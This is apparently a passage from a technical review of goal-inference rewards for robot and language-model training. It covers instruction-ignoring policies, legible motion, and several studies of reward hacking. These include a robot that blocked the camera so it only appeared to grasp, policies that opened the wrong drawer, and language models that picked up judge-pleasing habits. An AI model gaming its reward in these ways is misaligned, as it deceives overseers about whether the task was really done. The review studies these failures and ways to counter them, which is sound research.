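The researchers recorded how often each policy touched the object named in the new instruction, how often it completed the new task, and how often it completed the task it had practised in that scene.

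| Policy | Touched the new object | Completed the new task | Completed the practised task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT also completed 69.1% of its ordinary tasks without an instruction, compared with 97.1% with one. On a set of tasks where the scene stayed the same and only the instruction identified the task, it completed 10% without an instruction.

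Across the three policies, on a set of 15 tasks, removing the practised object raised the rate of touching the new object from 39.0% to 64.4% and doubled success at the new task from 20.0% to 40.0%. The practised object had evidently been drawing the policies away from the instructed task.

If someone asks one of these robots to do the task it has practised, it will probably succeed, and even an excellent judge couldn't tell from the video whether it followed the instruction. Giving it a different instruction in the same scene would help show whether it does. Low success at the new tasks doesn't by itself prove that a policy ignored the instruction, since the new tasks may also be harder. The fact that the robots often complete the old tasks instead is much stronger evidence.

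Fang and colleagues also used a comparison to improve the policies. They calculated one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerated the difference:

a = a(no instruction) + ω[a(instruction) − a(no instruction)].

Setting ω above 1 gives the instruction more influence than usual. When a separately trained policy provided the action predicted without an instruction, this setting raised π0.5's success at the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced its completion of the practised tasks from 60.9% to 36.2%.

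### Allowing for goals that are easy to reach

A judge can also compare a trajectory with what an agent would do under other goals. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025) propose a method that infers a goal from one demonstration. They warn against assuming that people spend most of their time in the states they value most. For example, someone who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding doesn't enjoy flying twice as much as weddings.

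Let R(g, τ) be the total reward that trajectory τ would earn if the goal were g. Under the method's assumptions about how agents choose actions, the probability of the goal is

P(g | τ) ∝ P(g) exp[R(g, τ) − log Z(g)].

Z(g) measures how easily trajectories in general earn reward for the goal g. Subtracting its logarithm makes a trajectory count as evidence for g only if it earns more reward for g than expected.

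For example, suppose the robot's trajectory earns a reward of 5 for the goal "be in the kitchen" and 4 for "put the mug in the sink". With equal priors and no correction, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in favour of the kitchen goal. But almost any trajectory in this kitchen would earn the first reward, so log Z might be 4.8 for the kitchen goal and only 1 for the mug goal. Subtracting log Z gives corrected scores of 0.2 and 3, and the odds become 16 to 1 in favour of the mug goal.

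Calculating Z(g) directly is difficult, so Wantlin and colleagues have an agent practise reaching many goals that it sets for itself. A neural network learns to infer the goal from each practice trajectory. Given a demonstration from another agent, the network infers a goal, and the first agent tries to reach that goal using the policy it learned in practice.

In simulated tasks, this method imitated the demonstrations better than either copying the nearest recorded action or using an earlier method that averages information from all the demonstrated states. Most of the demonstrators were trained with a closely related algorithm, so they fit the method's assumptions well. A person or a half-trained robot might fit those assumptions less closely.

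The method also treats goals as states, which creates two problems. In the mug example, a complete description of the final state would include the spoon and the running water, so someone would have to decide which features can be part of a goal. The final state may also leave out the goal, as when an agent throws a ball to a certain height and the ball falls back down. Wantlin and colleagues handled running and jumping by including position and speed in the possible goals.

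### Imagined runs and real ones

Asking a judge what the robot would have done with the water cut off would be easier than running that test, but the answer depends on the judge's existing assumptions about the robot. If one assumption is that the robot's goal was to wash the mug, the judge will predict that the robot looks for water, and that prediction can't then count as evidence that washing was the goal.

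This follows from the rules of probability. If the judge imagines each possible outcome o as often as it expects that outcome to happen, its average belief afterwards is the same as before:

Σ P(o) P(g | o) = P(g).

Imagined runs can still help the judge notice a goal it had overlooked, or choose which change to test. If two goals would lead to the same behaviour with the spoon removed but different behaviour with the mug already in the sink, only the second test is worth running.

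Real runs can provide new evidence, but they take time. In GRPO, a policy might make eight attempts at each instruction. Following up every attempt in three altered kitchens would add 24 runs, quadrupling the total. The policy also changes during training, so the results may soon be out of date. Such tests take much less time and effort in a simulator. With a real robot, someone usually has to put everything back between runs, as people did in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

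Recordings of other tasks in the same kitchen can sometimes be used instead. If the robot turns on the tap in nine out of ten attempts with the mug, and just as often when putting away a plate, the water probably has little to do with the mug instruction. If it turns on the tap only during the mug task, the evidence is less clear, because its arm may not go near the tap when it handles plates.

### What one environment reveals about another

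Even unlimited observations in one environment may not determine what an agent will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an observer can infer if the agent always takes the action it expects to be best and has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the original environment.

In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose health also depends on their blood pressure. The observer knows how often each treatment works and how the results vary with blood pressure. Now suppose every patient takes a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one particular level. Two models of the disease fit all the original data but disagree about the new situation:

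| Model of the disease | Patients helped by A | Patients helped by B | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 20% | 80% | B |
| second | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer doesn't know which model the AI system has learned, so they can't rule out either treatment. The data do narrow the possible range of B's expected advantage over A, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8.

For two treatments and a result that is either good or bad, an observer can be sure that the system will prefer B to A if

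P(good result and condition z | B) + P(bad result and condition z | A) > 1,

where z is the condition that will apply to everyone in the new environment. Neither probability can be larger than the frequency of z under that treatment. In the example, the relevant blood pressure occurs in 40% of patients under either treatment, so the sum can't exceed 0.8, and no pattern of results would be enough to predict the choice. If nobody has ever cut off the water in the robot's kitchen, the sum is zero.

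Observing the agent in several environments narrows down its possible goals. But if the agent knows that something has changed and neither it nor the observer knows how, the original data can't rule out any decision the agent might make.

These calculations assume that the observer can measure what the agent is trying to maximise, but an observer inferring a goal doesn't know what that is. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned to value something slightly different from patients' measured health. If a good measured result counts as good for the system at least 90% of the time, the range for B's advantage widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. With no known connection between measured health and what the system values, its behaviour in the original environment places no limit on its preferences in the new one.

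The bounds cover every model that fits the data, including some that a person would consider far-fetched. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds tighten when the observer knows more about which factors influence one another. A judge watching the robot can use such knowledge too. It knows, for instance, that closing a valve stops the water without making the mug any harder to lift, so it doesn't have to treat a kitchen without water as completely unfamiliar.

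## What does a policy learn when it is trained on the inferred goal?

Training changes which trajectories a judge evaluates, which can lower the judge's accuracy. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts to put the mug in the sink, of which 100 succeed. The judge gives full reward to all the successes and, by mistake, to nine of the 900 failures, so it is right 99.1% of the time. If training removes every kind of attempt that got no reward and keeps the rest in the same proportions, 91.7% of the robot's attempts will succeed and the rest will be failures that the judge rewards. The same judge will then be right only 91.7% of the time. Its accuracy will fall further if the rewarded failures are easier to repeat than the successes.

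### Movement that is easy to read

A policy can also get more reward by making its successes easier to recognise. Roboticists have produced this effect on purpose in robots that work beside people. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties that can conflict. Movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. A direct reach for one of two neighbouring mugs is predictable, but for much of the way an observer can't tell which mug the robot is reaching for.

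In a fuller version of this work, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, score the legibility of a path ξ as a weighted average over time:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

G* is the robot's real goal, and f(t) gives more weight to early moments. The probability comes from inverse planning. If the hand started at S and has reached Q, then

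P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) exp[−C(path so far) − V(Q, G) + V(S, G)],

where C is the cost of the path and V is the lowest cost of reaching goal G from a given point. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. Only the change in the remaining cost of each goal matters, and the robot loses nothing by wasting effort.

Suppose two mugs are 2 units apart, and the hand starts midway between them and some distance back. If the remaining cost is half the squared distance to the mug, the odds in favour of the right-hand mug are exp(2x), where x is how far the hand has moved to the right.

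| Position of the hand | x | Probability of the right-hand mug |
|---|---|---|
| on the centre line | 0 | 50% |
| halfway across | 0.5 | 73% |
| in line with the right-hand mug | 1 | 88% |
| one unit beyond it | 2 | 98% |

A direct reach never goes beyond x = 1, but a robot that maximises legibility swings out to the right and then comes back. Animators use the same kind of exaggeration, but Dragan and Srinivasa didn't program it in. They also show that in a case like this the exaggeration has no limit, because moving further to the right always raises the legibility score. When there is an obstacle in the way, the most legible path can pass closer to it than an observer would expect. But with three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct one, since a swing to either side would suggest that the robot is reaching for a neighbouring object.

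Exaggerating a movement helps real observers infer its goal only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa capped the cost of the path at seven different levels and tested the results on 297 people. Legibility improved until the cap reached 40 and then stopped improving. In a follow-up with 90 people who saw only the first half of the movement, the group with a cap of 320 was less confident about the goal than the group with a cap of 40, and more inclined to believe that the robot was going for neither object. The formula can't represent that belief, because it divides all the probability among the listed goals.

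### When readability is worth paying for

A goal-inference reward has the same form as the legibility score. If the similarity function gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, the expected reward is P(g | τ), the probability that the judge names the instruction g after seeing the trajectory τ. This is the legibility score with all the weight on the last moment. Averaged over many attempts, the reward is

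E[r] = p q₁ + (1 − p) q₀,

where p is the success rate, q₁ is how often the judge names the instruction after a success, and q₀ is how often it does so after a failure. The policy can raise its reward by increasing any of the three.

| Change | p | q₁ | q₀ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| more successes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| more readable successes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
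| more readable failures | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

In this invented example, the robot gains more from either kind of readability than from succeeding more often.

It can be useful for a robot to succeed in a way that makes its goal easier to infer. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) found that predictable and legible movement improved performance when a person and a robot worked together on a physical task, and increased people's trust and comfort. Rewarding behavior that makes the goal clear may also discourage side effects. If the intended goal is "put the mug in the sink", leaving the tap alone makes that a more likely interpretation than "rinse the mug", so the robot receives more reward even without a separate penalty for running the water.

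But someone working beside the robot needs to know its goal early. A judge that scores the finished video gives no extra reward for an early signal, so the robot may learn gestures that help only the judge. It may also abandon good ways of doing the task that the judge misinterprets. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a robot pulled a drawer open as instructed, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave it only 2 out of 5.

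### The hand in front of the camera

A well-known readable failure comes from work with human judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by asking people to compare pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. A reward model learned to predict which clip a person would prefer, and the policy learned to maximise the predicted reward. People kept comparing new clips as the policy improved.

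OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a robot that was meant to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Someone who took the hand overlapping the object on screen as a sign of grasping might have been right about most ordinary attempts, but the policy could learn to produce the overlap without the grasp. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

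Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting human feedback only at the start of training. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same rally could repeat endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and it had learned it from behaviour that the policy no longer produced. They conclude that human feedback has to continue throughout training. Continued feedback would not have been enough in the grasping case, because a person looking through the same camera would have kept making the same mistake.

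### Opening the wrong drawer

Training on a model's judgements can work. FLIP's rewards slightly improved a text model's benchmark scores, and D&A's rewards taught a robot arm to pick up the right fruit, although TOPReward's did not. Other runs have failed completely. In one, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* trained a policy on a nut-assembly task using only a vision-language model's rewards. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

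*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng et al., 2026) found the same pattern with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as judges, which stronger models have since replaced. Robots started with random actions and learned only from a judge's rewards. Their policies quickly found behaviour that the judges scored highly but that didn't accomplish the task. The researchers then trained their own judge, partly on videos with random actions inserted or sections reversed. Robots trained with it succeeded at 24 of 40 tasks, compared with fewer than 10 for each of the other judges.

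Mistakes are harder to notice when real success is rising too. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At first, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in another 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points, under different rewards.

| Source of the reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
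|---|---|---|
| simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Liang and colleagues built the reward model Robometer, and Lee and colleagues built RoboReward-8B. Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a physical robot. Success rose both after training with Robometer and after training on task completion, but wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% with Robometer and only to 10.0% with task completion.

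Robometer ranked a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. It had looked accurate beforehand because it ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of those failures were attempts that achieved very little.

The training method explains why both outcomes grew. Many algorithms penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The best policy under such a penalty gives each trajectory the probability

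P_new(τ) ∝ P_old(τ) exp[r(τ)/α],

where a smaller α means a weaker penalty. Suppose successes earn 0.6, wrong-drawer failures 0.55 and other failures 0.2. These rewards are invented, but the starting rates are close to the real ones.

| Penalty | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| α = 0.5 | 28% | 21% | 51% |
| α = 0.2 | 46% | 29% | 25% |
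| α = 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

At first, successes and wrong-drawer failures both replace low-scoring attempts. Once few of those attempts remain, one starts to replace the other. If the wrong drawer scored slightly higher than the right one, the last row would be reversed, and the success rate would rise and then collapse.

Before any training, Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble in a second task, stacking a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

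A goal-inference reward based on word overlap would have the same weakness. If articles are ignored, "open the upper drawer" scores 0.67 against "open the middle drawer", while "reach for the drawer" scores 0.33. Even if the judge correctly inferred that the robot was opening the upper drawer, the reward would still encourage that mistake.

The last row of the earlier results shows the effect of a fix. Before scoring an attempt, Luo and colleagues re-rendered its images with every object the instruction didn't name back in its starting position. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looked like one that had moved nothing. The method needs no human labels, but it hides side effects. If the robot opened both the middle drawer and the upper one, the re-rendered images would show only the middle drawer open, as instructed.

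### Habits that spread

Language models also develop habits in response to a judge. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write short stories and a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward came from models that predict which text people prefer. These reward models don't infer goals, but they can similarly give high scores to text that has the signs of a good answer without being one.

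Over 200 training steps, the reward kept rising, but scores on outside benchmarks rose and then fell. The study compares this with Dynalize, a method that adds penalties during training. The counselling benchmark runs from 1 to 6 and the story benchmark from 0 to 100.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
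| with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores, looks for bad habits among the high-scoring ones, and may write a new penalty. A judge then checks every answer for the listed habits, and each one it finds lowers the reward by 0.5. The method drops a penalty when the policy stops triggering it.

The list for counselling grew to 20 habits, including asking several questions at once, offering a menu of options, repeating the patient's words at length before asking anything, and crediting patients with insights they hadn't expressed. Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In the other task, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

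Many of these habits would be harmless in a single reply. For example, repeating what a patient said can show that the counsellor was listening. A reward model that is given one reply at a time can't detect that the policy does this with everyone. Letting the policy continue its own conversations for up to four replies, so that the reward model was also given the earlier ones, didn't prevent the decline either.

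The reward model didn't score the reasoning that the policy writes before an answer, but the habits spread there too. On story-writing prompts, the share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

Over 90% of the counselling replies from the model trained without penalties showed at least one listed habit. The average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two when the model was trained with penalties. This comparison favours Dynalize because the list came from its own training run, so the benchmark results are better evidence. The same language model wrote the penalties and scored the benchmarks, but when two other models rescored the counselling conversations, the gaps were at least as large.

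Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They retrained it after adding about 15,000 comparisons between good replies and replies with the listed habits to its original 30,000 or so, then used it to train a new policy. The new policy's benchmark score rose and fell as before, and most of its bad habits were new. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary test data had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so that test did not reveal the problem.

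### Is it enough to rank trajectories correctly?

Rahman and Wachs, in *Inference-Based Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a condition under which a policy can safely learn from inferred rewards. Let R̂(τ) be the total inferred reward for a trajectory and R(τ) the total true reward. For any two trajectories,

if R̂(τ₁) ≤ R̂(τ₂), then R(τ₁) ≤ R(τ₂).

As written, the condition requires any two trajectories with equal inferred rewards to have equal true rewards, because it applies in both directions. Ambiguity can easily violate this. If the judge gives full reward to the attempt with the slipped mug, that attempt gets the same inferred reward as a success, but its true reward is 0.

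Ignoring ties would not be enough. If the judge names washing as the goal of a successful attempt, that attempt gets less reward than the one in which the mug slipped, and the ranking is wrong.

Rahman and Wachs also state a lemma that, under their condition, any policy update that increases the expected inferred reward also increases the expected true reward. The lemma is false because an expected reward depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. The following counterexample uses three trajectories that satisfy the condition and have no ties.

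| Trajectory | Inferred reward | True reward | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drop the mug | 0 | 0 | 0% | 80% |
| B: put the mug in the sink | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| C: put it there very neatly | 10 | 1.1 | 0% | 20% |

The new policy doubles the expected inferred reward, from 1 to 2, but cuts the expected true reward from 1 to 0.22. The robot gives up a reliable success for a less certain one that the judge overrates. Dividing the inferred rewards by 10, so that they lie between 0 and 1, does not change which policy the training favors.

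According to the proof sketch, policy-gradient methods make trajectories with higher inferred rewards more likely, and these trajectories also have higher true rewards. But an update can also make bad trajectories more likely. Suppose the policy is a softmax with one adjustable number per trajectory and starts with probabilities of 1%, 98% and 1% for A, B and C. A small step along the exact gradient moves probability away from B, with about 28% of it going to A and 72% to C. This raises the expected inferred reward but lowers the expected true reward.

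The conclusion does hold for updates that only move probability up the ranking. The exponential formula from the drawer example does this, because it multiplies each trajectory's probability by a factor that grows with the inferred reward. Even then, the condition only keeps the average true reward from falling. In the drawer example with α = 0.2, success rose from 17% to 46%, but wrong-drawer failures also rose, from 14% to 29%. If the true reward is 1 for success and 0 for any failure, it doesn't reflect the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

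Rahman and Wachs measured how well CLIP's similarity scores ranked trajectories in simple simulations. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the rank correlation with the true reward was 0.981 for the prompt "keep the pole upright" and 0.979 for a prompt saying that the pole had fallen over. If the scores reflected the prompt's meaning, the second prompt should have reversed the ranking. It probably didn't because the scores are positive at every step, so longer episodes get higher totals under any prompt, and longer episodes are also better in CartPole. A high correlation on a test like this is therefore weak evidence that the scores reflect the goal.

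In another test, a simulated two-legged robot was trained on the prompt "A robot walking upright steadily". After 500,000 training steps, its episodes lasted an average of 715 steps, compared with 476 for a robot trained on the true reward. It had learned to walk stably and upright, but backwards. The prompt didn't give a direction, and episode length doesn't show which way the robot went.
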